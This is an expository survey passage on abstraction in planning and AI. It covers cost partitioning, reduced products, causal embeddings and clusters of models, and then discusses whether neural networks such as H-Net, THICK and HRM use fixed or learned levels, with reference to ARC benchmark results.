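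On a process account, the agent should respond to the contradiction itself. When two diets with the same total cholesterol have different effects, it should split the total into LDL and HDL, much as a planner splits an abstract state after a plan fails. It should then test the new description on diets that it didn't use to make the split, because an agent that can pick any map after seeing the results can nearly always make the levels appear to agree. Letting the agent translate its own goals is riskier, because no failed prediction will reveal a bad translation. The boiler controller could decide that caloric corresponds to nothing, and that a cold tank is therefore as good as a hot one.

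## How several abstractions can be used together

A builder deciding where to dig may need both a street map and a map of the water mains. Wentworth uses this example to ask how an agent can use several maps consistently when they answer different questions. A street map wouldn't show the pipes, however detailed it was. The builder has to find the same spot on both maps, then check that a hole there wouldn't block the road or hit a pipe.

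An agent that combines abstractions can learn things that none of them contains alone, but it can also make mistakes by counting the same cost twice or pairing facts that don't belong together.

### Nested and disjoint descriptions

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines a level of abstraction as a finite set of *observables*. An observable is a variable with a set of possible values and a statement of what it represents, such as a person's height in metres.

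Levels are *nested* if each one refines the last. For example, a coarse description of a traffic light gives its colour as red, amber or green, and a finer one gives the wavelength. Every wavelength the light can show belongs to one colour, so the finer description determines the coarser one. The courier robot's cells and rooms are also nested.

Levels are *disjoint* if they have no observables in common, like plans of a house's plumbing and its telephone lines. Floridi and Sanders say that levels more often overlap, as plans of the plumbing and the electricity would. The builder's two maps overlap too, because both show positions, which the builder needs to line them up.

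Floridi and Sanders point out that nested and disjoint levels are interchangeable in theory. Someone could draw the plumbing and the telephone lines on one plan, and the separate plumbing plan would then be a coarser version of it. Erasing the plumbing from the combined plan would leave a telephone plan that is disjoint from the plumbing plan. Both arrangements hold the same information, but the choice affects how easily an agent can find what it needs.

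Floridi and Sanders' best example of disjoint levels is a game of chess seen in two ways. In "files-chess", the observer sees only which file (a column running from one player to the other) each piece is on. A rook that moves along its file seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. In "ranks-chess", the observer sees only each piece's rank, or row. Either game alone is almost impossible to follow, but Floridi and Sanders say the two together recover the original game, since a file and a rank determine a square.

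Combining the two views recovers the board only if the observer can tell which rook is which. Suppose White has rooks on a1 and h4. Files-chess shows one rook on the a-file and one on the h-file, and ranks-chess shows one on the first rank and one on the fourth. Rooks on a4 and h1 would look the same in both views. To tell these positions apart, the observer needs each piece to have the same label in both views, which would make the views overlap.

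### Adding estimates without counting a cost twice

Planners often combine abstractions to estimate the cost of reaching a goal. Suppose a courier has to load parcel P, load parcel Q and drive both to the same address. Loading each parcel costs 1 and the drive costs 4, so the true cost is 6. One abstraction ignores Q, so it counts only loading P and driving, which cost 5. Another ignores P and also gives 5. Both figures are lower bounds on the true cost, because ignoring a parcel can't increase the cost.

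| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Valid lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger | 5 | Yes |
| Add them | 5 + 5 = 10 | No |
| Split the cost of the drive equally, then add | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |

The plain sum is too high because it counts the drive twice. A planner that used this sum might hire a messenger for 8, calculating that no plan could cost less than 10. Taking the larger estimate is safe, but it ignores the cost of loading the other parcel. If each abstraction counts only 2 for the drive, their sum is correct.

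This method is *cost partitioning*. It gives each abstraction its own cost for every action, and the costs for an action must not add up to more than the action really costs:

*c*₁(*a*) + *c*₂(*a*) + … + *c*ₙ(*a*) ≤ *c*(*a*), for every action *a*

The planner finds the lowest-cost plan in each abstraction, using that abstraction's share of the costs, then adds the results. The sum is a lower bound on the cost of the lowest-cost real plan. Every abstraction still allows that plan, so each estimate is at most the abstraction's share of the plan's cost, and the shares add up to no more than the plan's true cost.

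*Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning* (Seipp, Keller and Helmert, 2020) gives an example with four actions that cost 4, 1, 4 and 1. Two abstractions each estimate a total cost of 5, so taking the maximum also gives 5. Dividing the action costs between the abstractions and adding the resulting estimates gives 5 + 3 = 8.

### Choosing how to split the costs

The best way to split the cost of the drive depends on the situation. Suppose the courier is back at the depot after delivering P, so only Q remains and the true cost is 5. If the cost of the drive is still split equally, the abstraction for P gives 0 and the one for Q gives 3. Their total of 3 is worse than the larger of the original estimates, which are now 0 and 5. Giving the full cost of the drive to the abstraction for Q would raise the total to 5.

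Katz and Domshlak (2008), in *Optimal Additive Composition of Abstraction-based Admissible Heuristics*, say that earlier experiments were inconclusive because adding estimates with a split of the costs chosen in advance did better in some states, while taking the maximum did better in others. They show how to find the best split for any given state in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the task. The best split never gives a lower total than the largest single estimate, because one permitted split assigns every cost to the abstraction with that estimate.

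A planner may examine millions of states, however, and even a manageable calculation takes too long if the planner repeats it in each one. *Saturated cost partitioning* is a faster method that doesn't always find the best split:

1. Give the first abstraction the full cost of every action, and work out the cost of reaching the goal from each of its abstract states.
2. Lower the cost of each action as far as possible without changing any of those results.
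3. Pass the unused costs to the next abstraction and repeat.

In the courier's case, suppose the abstraction that tracks P comes first. It needs 1 for loading P and all 4 for the drive, but nothing for loading Q. That leaves 1 for the abstraction that tracks Q, so the total is 5 + 1 = 6, which is the true cost. But if the courier has already delivered P, the same split gives 0 + 1 = 1, whereas starting with Q would have given the true cost of 5.

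Seipp and colleagues found that changing the order can turn a perfect estimate into a very inaccurate one, and that often no single order works well in every state. They therefore prepare splits for several orders and use the highest total in each state. Taking the highest is safe because every total is a lower bound.

### How much cost partitioning helps

*Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of splitting action costs among abstractions on 348 planning tasks of six kinds, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The greedy zero-one method gives the whole cost of each action to one abstraction. The learned method uses a neural network to predict the best split.

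| Method | All tasks solved (of 348) | Miconic (of 150) | Logistics (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 285 | 146 | 26 |
| Greedy zero-one | 198 | 70 | 27 |
| Optimal for each state | 157 | 50 | 33 |
| Learned (best version) | 137 | 40 | 18 |

The optimal split came third overall because it took so long to compute, although it did best on the logistics tasks. The saturated method's lead depends heavily on one kind of task. It solved 87 more tasks than the greedy method, and 76 of those were in Miconic, which is about moving passengers by lift.

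Unusually, the learned method's estimate is a valid lower bound however badly the network predicts, because the network's last layer turns its output into shares that always add up to 1. A poor prediction can slow the search but can't cause the planner to accept a suboptimal plan. The learned method usually examined fewer states than the greedy one on tasks that both solved, but it spent much longer on each state. Prediction took only 3.42 per cent of the evaluation time, and most of the rest went on preparing the network's input and calculating costs in the abstractions.

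Barral and colleagues didn't test the plain maximum, so their results don't show how much planners gain by splitting costs. Other evidence suggests the gain is large. Sievers, Pommerening and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-Partitioned Merge-and-Shrink Heuristics for Optimal Classical Planning*, found that saturated partitioning significantly improved another family of abstractions on standard tasks. Höft, Speck and Seipp, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Saturated Post-Hoc Optimization in Classical Planning*, describe cost partitioning as the foundation of the strongest current estimates for planners that must find a lowest-cost plan.

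### Letting descriptions correct each other

Abstractions can also make each other more precise. If one abstraction describes a whole number as being from 4 to 6 and another describes it as odd, the number must be 5. The range alone allows three numbers, and "odd" alone allows infinitely many.

The computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this kind of combination, the *reduced product*, in 1979, while developing methods for proving facts about a computer program without running it. An analyser that does this keeps a description of each variable that covers every value the variable could have. If it keeps two descriptions, only values that fit both are possible. The reduced product replaces them with the tightest pair that still covers all those values, so "between 4 and 8" and "odd" become "between 5 and 7" and "odd".

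The analyser can get a more precise result by making this correction before the next calculation. Suppose the program squares a number that is odd and between 4 and 6. If the analyser has already narrowed the range to 5, it calculates the square as 25. If it keeps the two descriptions separate until after the squaring, it gets a range of 16 to 36 and the description "odd". Combining these leaves ten possible values, the odd numbers from 17 to 35.

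The courier robot can combine its two divisions of the floor in the same way. The north-east room has nine cells and the fourth column has six, but only three cells are in both. If the robot knows it is in that room and that column, it has narrowed its position to three cells, even though neither grouping is finer than the other. Ho and colleagues' model of human planning uses a similar principle to combine the effects in a construal.

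Finding the tightest pair of descriptions is easy for ranges and odd numbers, but it can take too much computing when the descriptions cover relations among thousands of variables. Practical analysers therefore often exchange only some of the information. The result is still correct but may be less precise than the tightest pair.

### Joining causal models of different parts

Scientists often have detailed models of separate parts of a system and want one coarse model of the whole. Causal abstraction, which requires two models to make consistent predictions about interventions, normally matches one detailed model to an entire coarse one. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) extend it to a detailed model that covers only part of the coarse one, and call this kind of match an *embedding*.

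In one example, a researcher wants a model of how predators and human hunters affect deer and squirrels in a forest. One existing model covers hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The researcher makes the second model coarser by adding wolves and eagles together as "predators" and the two species of deer together as "deer". Both models then describe deer and squirrels in the same terms, so a single model can include both hunters and predators.

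Schooltink and Zennaro tested whether this improves estimates from data. They simulated a forest and drew 2,000 samples for one model and 4,000 for the other. One dataset counted the species of deer separately, but the embedding allowed them to pool the two. They then estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together. The error, where 0 is a perfect match with the truth, was 0.34 with one dataset alone, 0.77 with the other and 0.22 with both. This is one simulated example, and they attribute the improvement to the larger number of samples.

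Embeddings do not remove the problem of variables that merge different causes. In the simulation's equations, one more eagle lowers the number of squirrels by 4. One more wolf raises it by 0.5, because wolves eat fallow deer and fewer fallow deer means more squirrels. Adding a predator therefore has no single effect on squirrels, just as raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. A forester would need the more detailed model to predict the effect of releasing wolves.

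Two partial models can each fit perfectly without determining the whole. Suppose one survey finds hunters in half of all forests, another finds wolves in half of them, and both find the same number of deer everywhere. The surveys would look identical whether the hunters and wolves were in the same forests or in different ones. Schooltink and Zennaro use a similar example to prove that consistent embeddings need not determine a unique joint model. They conjecture that the joint model would be unique if the detailed models together covered every causal link and every hidden common cause.

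They also estimated how hunters and predators vary together. Neither dataset included both, so they filled in each missing value from the two most similar samples. They call this a naive choice, made for illustration. Any such method has to assume something about which hunters go with which predators, because the data do not show it.

### Different models for different inputs

A simple model may describe a neural network well on some inputs and badly on others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore combines several models and uses each for the inputs it fits.

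They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They then tested several models of what the network had computed at each layer by swapping internal activity between inputs, as in Geiger's earlier work. Up to layer 4, the network still represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had added all three. Between those layers, every informative model was only partly accurate. Among the models with a partial sum, the most accurate was the one in which the network had added the first two numbers but not yet the third.

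A partly accurate model is hard to interpret. If 70 per cent of swaps work, the model might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. A combined model is more specific. For instance, it could describe the network as adding the first two numbers first when the first number is small, and the last two first when it is larger.

When no informative model fits an input, Pîslar and colleagues use a trivial model that describes the network only as turning the three numbers into their sum. This model is always correct but explains nothing. They judge a combined model by the share of inputs it explains at a required level of accuracy without the trivial model.

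Their method assigns the inputs as follows:

1. Test each simple model on swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. For each model, start with the inputs on which it does best, and keep adding more until its accuracy would fall below the required level.
3. Choose the model that covers the most inputs and assign those inputs to it.
4. Repeat with the inputs that are left, and give the trivial model any that no other model can explain.

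They also trained the network to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they allowed no errors, single models explained half of the inputs or fewer, while two combinations of models explained 75 and 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, single models covered every input, so the combinations had no advantage.

These results show that a network can use different intermediate steps for different inputs, and that an average score can hide this. But the method has more freedom to fit the network than a single model does, because it chooses the groups after seeing which swaps work and counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. The researchers could test every input because there were only 64, or 1,000 in the addition task. In a larger task, they would need a rule to predict which model applies to untested inputs. A rule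 such as "small first numbers" would be much better evidence than a list of inputs, because other researchers could check it on new cases.

### Levins on clusters of models

The biologist Richard Levins argued that a science needs several abstractions that leave out different things. He held that no manageable model in population biology can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A model of the fish in one lake may give exact numbers but apply nowhere else, while a general model of predators and prey may apply to many species but give no usable number for any of them. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the conclusions on which they agree.

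One model of a forest might ignore the weather and another the ages of the deer. If both predict that removing wolves will increase the number of deer, the prediction probably doesn't depend on either omission. Suppose each model is wrong about the direction of such an effect 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong in about 6 per cent of the cases in which they agree. If their errors always coincide, perhaps because both leave out disease, the figure will still be 20 per cent.

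The value of a cluster of models depends on whether they leave out different things. Ten models that all leave out disease may be little better than one. Scientists can look for a missing factor by asking what all their models leave out, but they can't find it by counting how many models agree.

### Which abstraction prevails in a conflict

The methods differ in how far they guarantee a correct result and in how much work they require.

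| Method | Does the result stay valid? | Main cost | Who or what settles a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost partitioning | Yes, if each abstraction allows every real plan | Computing the split, perhaps in every state | Nobody needs to |
| Reduced product | Yes, if every description is true | Working out what each description implies for the others | The method detects some conflicts but can't settle them |
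| Causal embeddings | Only if each embedding is consistent, and the joint model may not be unique | Building the maps and filling in missing data | The researcher, or the larger dataset |
| Combined causal models | To the accuracy the researcher requires, on tested inputs | Testing swaps between all pairs of inputs | The model that covers the most inputs |
| Levins's cluster | No guarantee | Building and comparing several models | Scientists' judgement |

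Lower bounds can't contradict each other. If one abstraction shows that a delivery costs at least 3 and another shows that it costs at least 5, both bounds are correct, and the planner can use the higher one. This is a large part of why cost partitioning works so well without supervision.

Descriptions of what is true can contradict each other. If an analyser finds that a number is both odd and exactly 4, no value fits both descriptions. If both are sound, the program never reaches that point, which is useful to know. But if the robot's room map puts it in the north-west room and its column sensor puts it in the fifth column, no cell fits both. The robot must be in some cell, so one source is wrong, and the reduced product gives no way to tell which.

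Pooling datasets settles disagreements between them without anyone noticing. In Schooltink and Zennaro's simulation, the dataset with 4,000 samples had twice as much influence as the one with 2,000 on how deer and squirrels vary together. That is reasonable when both datasets describe the same forest accurately, but if the larger survey had miscounted the deer, its size would only make the error harder to correct. Pîslar and colleagues' method has a similar bias, because an input that two models explain equally well is assigned to the model that covers more inputs overall. This keeps the description simple but doesn't show which steps the network took.

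Combining abstractions also makes the fixed-scheme and process accounts harder to separate. In Barral and colleagues' tests, the saturated method used the same abstractions throughout each search but computed a new split in every state it evaluated. An engineer can therefore check each abstraction in advance and still let the planner set the weight of each one during the search. This is safe for lower bounds because every permitted split gives a valid bound. It is riskier for the builder, because if the street map and the water-main map put the same kerb a metre apart, giving each map half the weight would place the pipe where neither map shows it. The builder should find the pipe by digging a small trial hole by hand before bringing in a digger.

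## Whether trained neural networks keep fixed levels or form them as they run

Most language models use a fixed abstraction of text. Before the network runs, a program called a *tokenizer* cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, so "parcel" might be one piece and a rare surname several. The network receives these pieces rather than the individual letters. Another kind of network determines where to cut each sentence while processing it.

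The fixed-scheme account predicts that a network with levels set by a designer will do as well as one that forms its levels from the input. The process account predicts that the second network will do better when both have the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and use the same amount of computation. Otherwise, a higher score might only reflect a bigger network.

Training normally ends before anyone uses a network, so the network's rule for forming levels is fixed by then. The network still fits the process account if it changes how it groups its inputs during use, for example by treating two words as one unit in one sentence and as separate units in another.

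### A world model that jumps to the next change

*Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) describes THICK, a method for learning to predict an environment at two levels. The lower level predicts the next image. The higher level predicts the next important change, without labels showing which changes are important.

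The lower level stores a detailed memory, which changes at every step, and a small *context*, which seldom changes. The method works as follows:

1. At each step, a gate determines whether the context changes. Training penalizes every change, so the context stays the same unless changing it improves the predictions enough.
2. The lower level makes one prediction from everything it has stored and a coarser one without the detailed memory. The coarser prediction forces useful long-term information into the context.
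3. From any moment, the higher level learns to predict the situation and action just before the next change of context. It also predicts how long this will take and how much reward the agent will collect on the way, much like the model an agent needs for an option.
4. Several changes may be possible, so the higher level learns abstract actions that stand for different outcomes, such as grasping a ball or pushing it.
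5. The lower level uses the predicted situation and action to work out the new context. The higher level can then predict the change after that, which lets the model look far ahead in a few jumps.

In a game where the agent had to unlock a door, the context changed when the agent found the key, picked it up, opened the door and left the room. In a task with a robot arm, it changed when the arm grabbed a door handle.

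These jumps can help an agent learn from distant rewards. Gumbsch and colleagues added them to Dreamer, a system that learns by imagining short sequences of steps. The new version values a state by a weighted average, with 90 per cent of the weight on a short-range estimate and 10 per cent on an estimate from a jump. Suppose the courier robot imagines 15 steps ahead and the desk is 40 steps away. Early in training, the short-range estimate may be 0. If a jump reaches the desk and gives an estimate of 10, the combined value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the robot can already prefer this state to one with a value of 0.

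The version with jumps matched or beat ordinary Dreamer on all the dungeon-game tasks in the main comparison, and its advantage was larger on tasks with several subgoals. When Gumbsch and colleagues lengthened a corridor between the agent and its goal, the advantage tended to grow until the corridor was so long that neither version found the reward. In a separate test of planning with robot arms, the jumps made no notable difference on a short task with frequent rewards but helped when tasks were long or rewards were rare.

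Ordinary Dreamer has no higher level, so these results favour having two levels but don't show how to set them. Director is a closer comparison, because it has a higher level that works on a fixed timescale. It did best on one dungeon task and failed to learn the others. The fixed timescale may not explain these results, though, because Director also uses separate policies for its two levels, while THICK trains a single policy. THICK also needs someone to set a value, the penalty for changing the context. Gumbsch and colleagues say that this should ideally be tuned for every task, although one value worked well across similar tasks.

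### A network that learns where to cut text

Language offers a more direct test, because researchers can change how a model cuts text and keep much of the rest the same. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, present H-Net, which reads raw bytes (one for each letter or space in ordinary English) and learns to group them into chunks:

1. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector, which is a list of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it.
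2. A routing module compares each vector with the previous one and starts a new chunk if they differ enough.
3. The network keeps the vector at the start of each chunk and drops the rest. The main network, which has most of the parameters, works on this shorter sequence.
4. A smoothing step blends the result for a doubtful chunk with the result for the chunk before it.
5. The network copies each result to every byte in its chunk and adds back detail from the encoder. A small decoder then predicts the next byte.

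The score for starting a new chunk is

*p* = (1 − similarity) / 2

where the similarity between the two vectors, after a learned adjustment, runs from −1 to 1. A chunk starts when *p* is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.6 gives 0.2, so the current chunk continues, and a similarity of −0.4 gives 0.7, so a new one begins.

Smoothing lets the network learn where to cut. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, but a cut is all or nothing, so a small adjustment usually doesn't change it. With smoothing, a chunk that scores 0.7 contributes 70 per cent of the blended result and earlier chunks contribute the other 30 per cent, so a small change in the score makes a small change in the prediction. When Hwang and colleagues removed smoothing, the amount of compression fluctuated severely during training and predictions became substantially worse.

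The designers still choose how many levels the network has and roughly how long the chunks should be. A training penalty steers the average length towards their target, because the network might otherwise cut after almost every byte or hardly cut at all. They can add another level by making the main network a second H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones.

Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that used GPT-2's tokenizer. They also tested versions of H-Net with cuts set by a designer. At each of two scales, they trained all the models on the same text with about the same computation per byte. In the table, bits per byte measures how uncertain a model is about the next byte, so lower is better, and accuracy is the average over seven tests.

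| How the model cuts text | Parameters (smaller / larger scale) | Bits per byte | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokenizer | 760M / 1.3B | 0.756 / 0.730 | 53.3 / 55.5 |
| Every six bytes | 850M / not tested | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| At spaces and similar characters | 850M / 1.6B | 0.755 / 0.726 | 53.4 / 57.1 |
| One learned level | 680M / 1.3B | 0.755 / 0.728 | 53.6 / 56.2 |
| Two learned levels | 870M / 1.6B | 0.743 / 0.715 | 55.5 / 58.2 |

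Cutting every six bytes did worst, so putting the cuts in sensible places clearly helps. It's much less clear that the network has to find those places itself. Hwang and colleagues conclude from the training curves that one learned level beats cutting at spaces, but in the final scores it roughly ties at the smaller scale and does slightly worse at the larger one. The model with one learned level had learned to cut mostly at spaces anyway.

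That model had fewer parameters than the one that cut at spaces, which makes the tie more impressive. But its chunks were shorter, so its main network ran more often and had to be smaller to keep the computation equal.

Models with two learned levels scored best, and the second level often joined words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as". However, the main comparisons include no two-level model with cuts set by its designers, so the improvement could come from learning where to cut or just from having another level.

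On other kinds of data, the results depended on whether a good rule was already available. In computer code, where spaces are useful cues, the model with two learned levels tied with the model that cut at spaces (0.3161 and 0.3163 bits per byte). In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the learned levels did clearly better, with 0.703 bits per byte against 0.748 for the space rule and 0.740 for a tokenizer. The Chinese result is the best evidence for the process account in these experiments. But the space rule cut Chinese about every 3.4 bytes, close to one character, and a rule made for Chinese words would have been a stronger comparison.

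H-Net also scored higher than the Transformer with a tokenizer on altered text, such as text with random capitals or missing letters. Across five kinds of alteration, the smaller H-Net with two learned levels averaged 38.0 per cent and the Transformer averaged 30.9 per cent. The model that cut text at spaces averaged 36.8 per cent, so most of the gain did not require learned cuts.

### Subgoals inside a network that predicts actions

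A network may also form levels that nobody designed. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such levels in *autoregressive* models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. They trained the models on records of agents that visited coloured places in a set order, either by moving on a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The records contained what each agent observed and did, but no goals or rewards.

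The researchers then tried to use simple linear classifiers to read the agent's current subgoal from the grid model's internal activity. The classifiers became more accurate as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. Their accuracy also rose towards the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer. The model had therefore learned to represent the subgoals behind the moves, even though it was trained to predict only single moves.

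A subgoal might be readable from the network's activity without affecting its behaviour, so Kobayashi and colleagues also changed that activity directly. They used labelled subgoals to train a small linear controller for each subgoal, which changes the network's activity at one layer. When they switched on the controllers in the right order, the network had a high success rate on longer tasks with subgoals in orders it had never seen. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, perhaps because the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves.

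The next step was to find the subgoals without labels. The researchers froze the original network and trained a second one, the *metacontroller*, to steer it. During training, the metacontroller could look at the whole recorded sequence, including the future. At each step it proposed a code for a new controller, and a gate β between 0 and 1 set how much of the new code to use:

code now = β × new code + (1 − β) × previous code

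When β is near 0, the current controller stays active, and when β is near 1, a new one replaces it. A penalty limited how much information the codes could carry. Training did not explicitly require the gate to switch rarely, but it learned to stay near 0 and jump to almost 1 when the agent moved to another subgoal. In the robot task, the switches matched the true subgoal changes almost perfectly.

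Freezing the original network was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that learning to predict single moves had already produced the subgoals, and that further joint training lost that structure.

With the metacontroller, the agent could then learn difficult new tasks from rewards. It received a reward only after completing a whole sequence of subgoals, which the original network did by chance about once in a million attempts. GRPO, a common way of training language models with rewards, adjusts the choice of individual actions. It failed because it almost never had a success to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a policy that chose controller codes and made a new choice only when the gate switched. This method, *internal RL*, reached a high success rate.

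None of the alternatives, which included an earlier method for discovering abstract actions, the jointly trained metacontroller, and a version forced to choose a new code at every step, learned the tasks within a million episodes. The forced-switching version started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve. Longer actions therefore helped the agent find rewards by chance, and also helped it learn from them by leaving fewer choices to credit.

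This is strong evidence that a network without built-in levels can form useful ones, though Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their setup was controlled. The tasks were made of subgoals, so there was a clear set of abstract actions to find. The results also don't show that discovered subgoals are better than given ones, because the hand-labelled controllers worked well too. The metacontroller's gate and its way of turning codes into controllers stayed fixed while the agent learned new tasks, so, like Copycat, it made new combinations from a fixed vocabulary.

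### A network with two built-in speeds

Some designers build the levels into the network. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a small network (HRM) with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the modules' schedule as a set number of high-level cycles, each containing a set number of low-level steps. The schedule is the same for every puzzle, so HRM is a test of levels set by a designer.

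HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle. Its creators reported that it could solve Sudoku, large mazes and puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The creators credited HRM's success to its hierarchy and two timescales.

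ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tests that explanation. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on these puzzles, first checked HRM's scores. HRM solved 32 per cent of a hidden set from the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, while its creators had reported 41 per cent on public puzzles. It solved only 2 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. Without tuning, the Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. If the two speeds were the main reason for HRM's success, removing them should have reduced performance much more.

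HRM's repeated revision of its own answers mattered far more. The model feeds its answer back into itself and tries to improve it, up to a maximum number of rounds. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 percentage points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using these rounds in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

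HRM also learned less about ARC puzzles in general than its score suggests. It identifies each puzzle by a code that must have appeared in its training data, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without training on that puzzle's examples. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the 560 other puzzles in the original training set, HRM still scored 31 per cent.

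Other work suggests the same. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a single small network that, applied repeatedly, can match or exceed more complex hierarchical designs. ARC Prize named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

These results count heavily against HRM's two speeds as an explanation, but they don't show that abstraction is unimportant. The ordinary Transformer could have formed levels too, as Kobayashi's networks did. The results also don't support the process account, because a network can revise its answer many times while keeping the same description of the puzzle.

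### Right answers from unintended rules

A network can solve a puzzle without finding the abstraction the puzzle's designer had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rules as well as their answers. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

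One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. The rule happened to fit all the examples, but it used numbers the designers had assigned arbitrarily and gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 solved up to 77 per cent of them and people solved 73 per cent. But in o3's main test, about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with their correct answers.

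The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no colour numbers to sort. A stated rule may also differ from what the network did, although the answers followed from the stated rules in more than 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The results still show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used a particular abstraction.

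When shown pictures, the models instead stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With programming tools, o3 stated the rule 40 per cent of the time and produced the right grid 29 per cent of the time. It often found the right abstraction but failed to carry it out in detail, partly because the models struggled to read a grid's size from an image.

ARC scores have risen a great deal since then. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers a newer benchmark of interactive environments. Models connect to the test through software called a harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every provider, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing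 the model's context.

Only the 62.7 per cent score can be compared directly with the scores of other companies' models. The higher score is still relevant to abstraction, because managing the context can mean choosing which past details to keep. Part of the 37-point gap may therefore come from a scheme engineers built around the network. Neither score shows what rules Astra used. Beger and colleagues' percentages may also no longer hold for models this much stronger.

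### The same rule on ten grids

A model that has found the right rule should be able to use it more than once. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

If Qwen either understood a puzzle completely or not at all, the last two figures would both be 63 per cent. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles. The actual results fall between these extremes. Qwen seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles. For many others, it seems either to have a rule that works only in some cases or to have trouble applying the right one.

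A lack of examples may be part of the reason. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, VARC, from scratch. It solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle and in 58 per cent when given 24, which was more than any of the large models had managed with three.

The researchers then examined how Qwen represents a puzzle after reading its examples. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together in the network's activity than two with different labels. Chance would give 50 per cent. The early layers grouped puzzles mainly by the layout of the grid, and later layers grouped them mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object. The score for operations peaked at 73 per cent, in a layer where the score for the concepts that the puzzles were designed around was 65 per cent. When they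 compared only puzzles that looked alike, the score for operations fell by less than two points.

Qwen therefore forms a coarser description of the puzzle as it processes the examples, but not quite the one the designers intended. Mondorf and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. Nobody has yet shifted one of these representations towards "recolour" to see whether Qwen starts recolouring, the kind of test Kobayashi and colleagues ran with their controllers.

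### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments isolates whether a network does better with fixed levels or with levels it forms as it runs. H-Net comes closest, but comparing it with a tokenizer tests two differences at once. H-Net learns where to cut its input together with the rest of the network, and it also adjusts those cuts to the context. A network might benefit from learning the cuts this way even if they didn't depend on context.

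A better experiment would use three versions of H-Net, each with two levels:

- In one, a designer sets the cuts, for example at words and phrases.
- In another, researchers take the chunks that a trained H-Net uses most often, turn them into a fixed list, and train a new network with that list.
- In the third, the network chooses its cuts as it reads.

The three versions would need the same average chunk length at each level, so that they could have equal numbers of parameters and use equal computation. If the third version beat the other two, the process account would be right about this task. If the fixed list did just as well, the benefit would come from learning good levels, and the network could keep them fixed.

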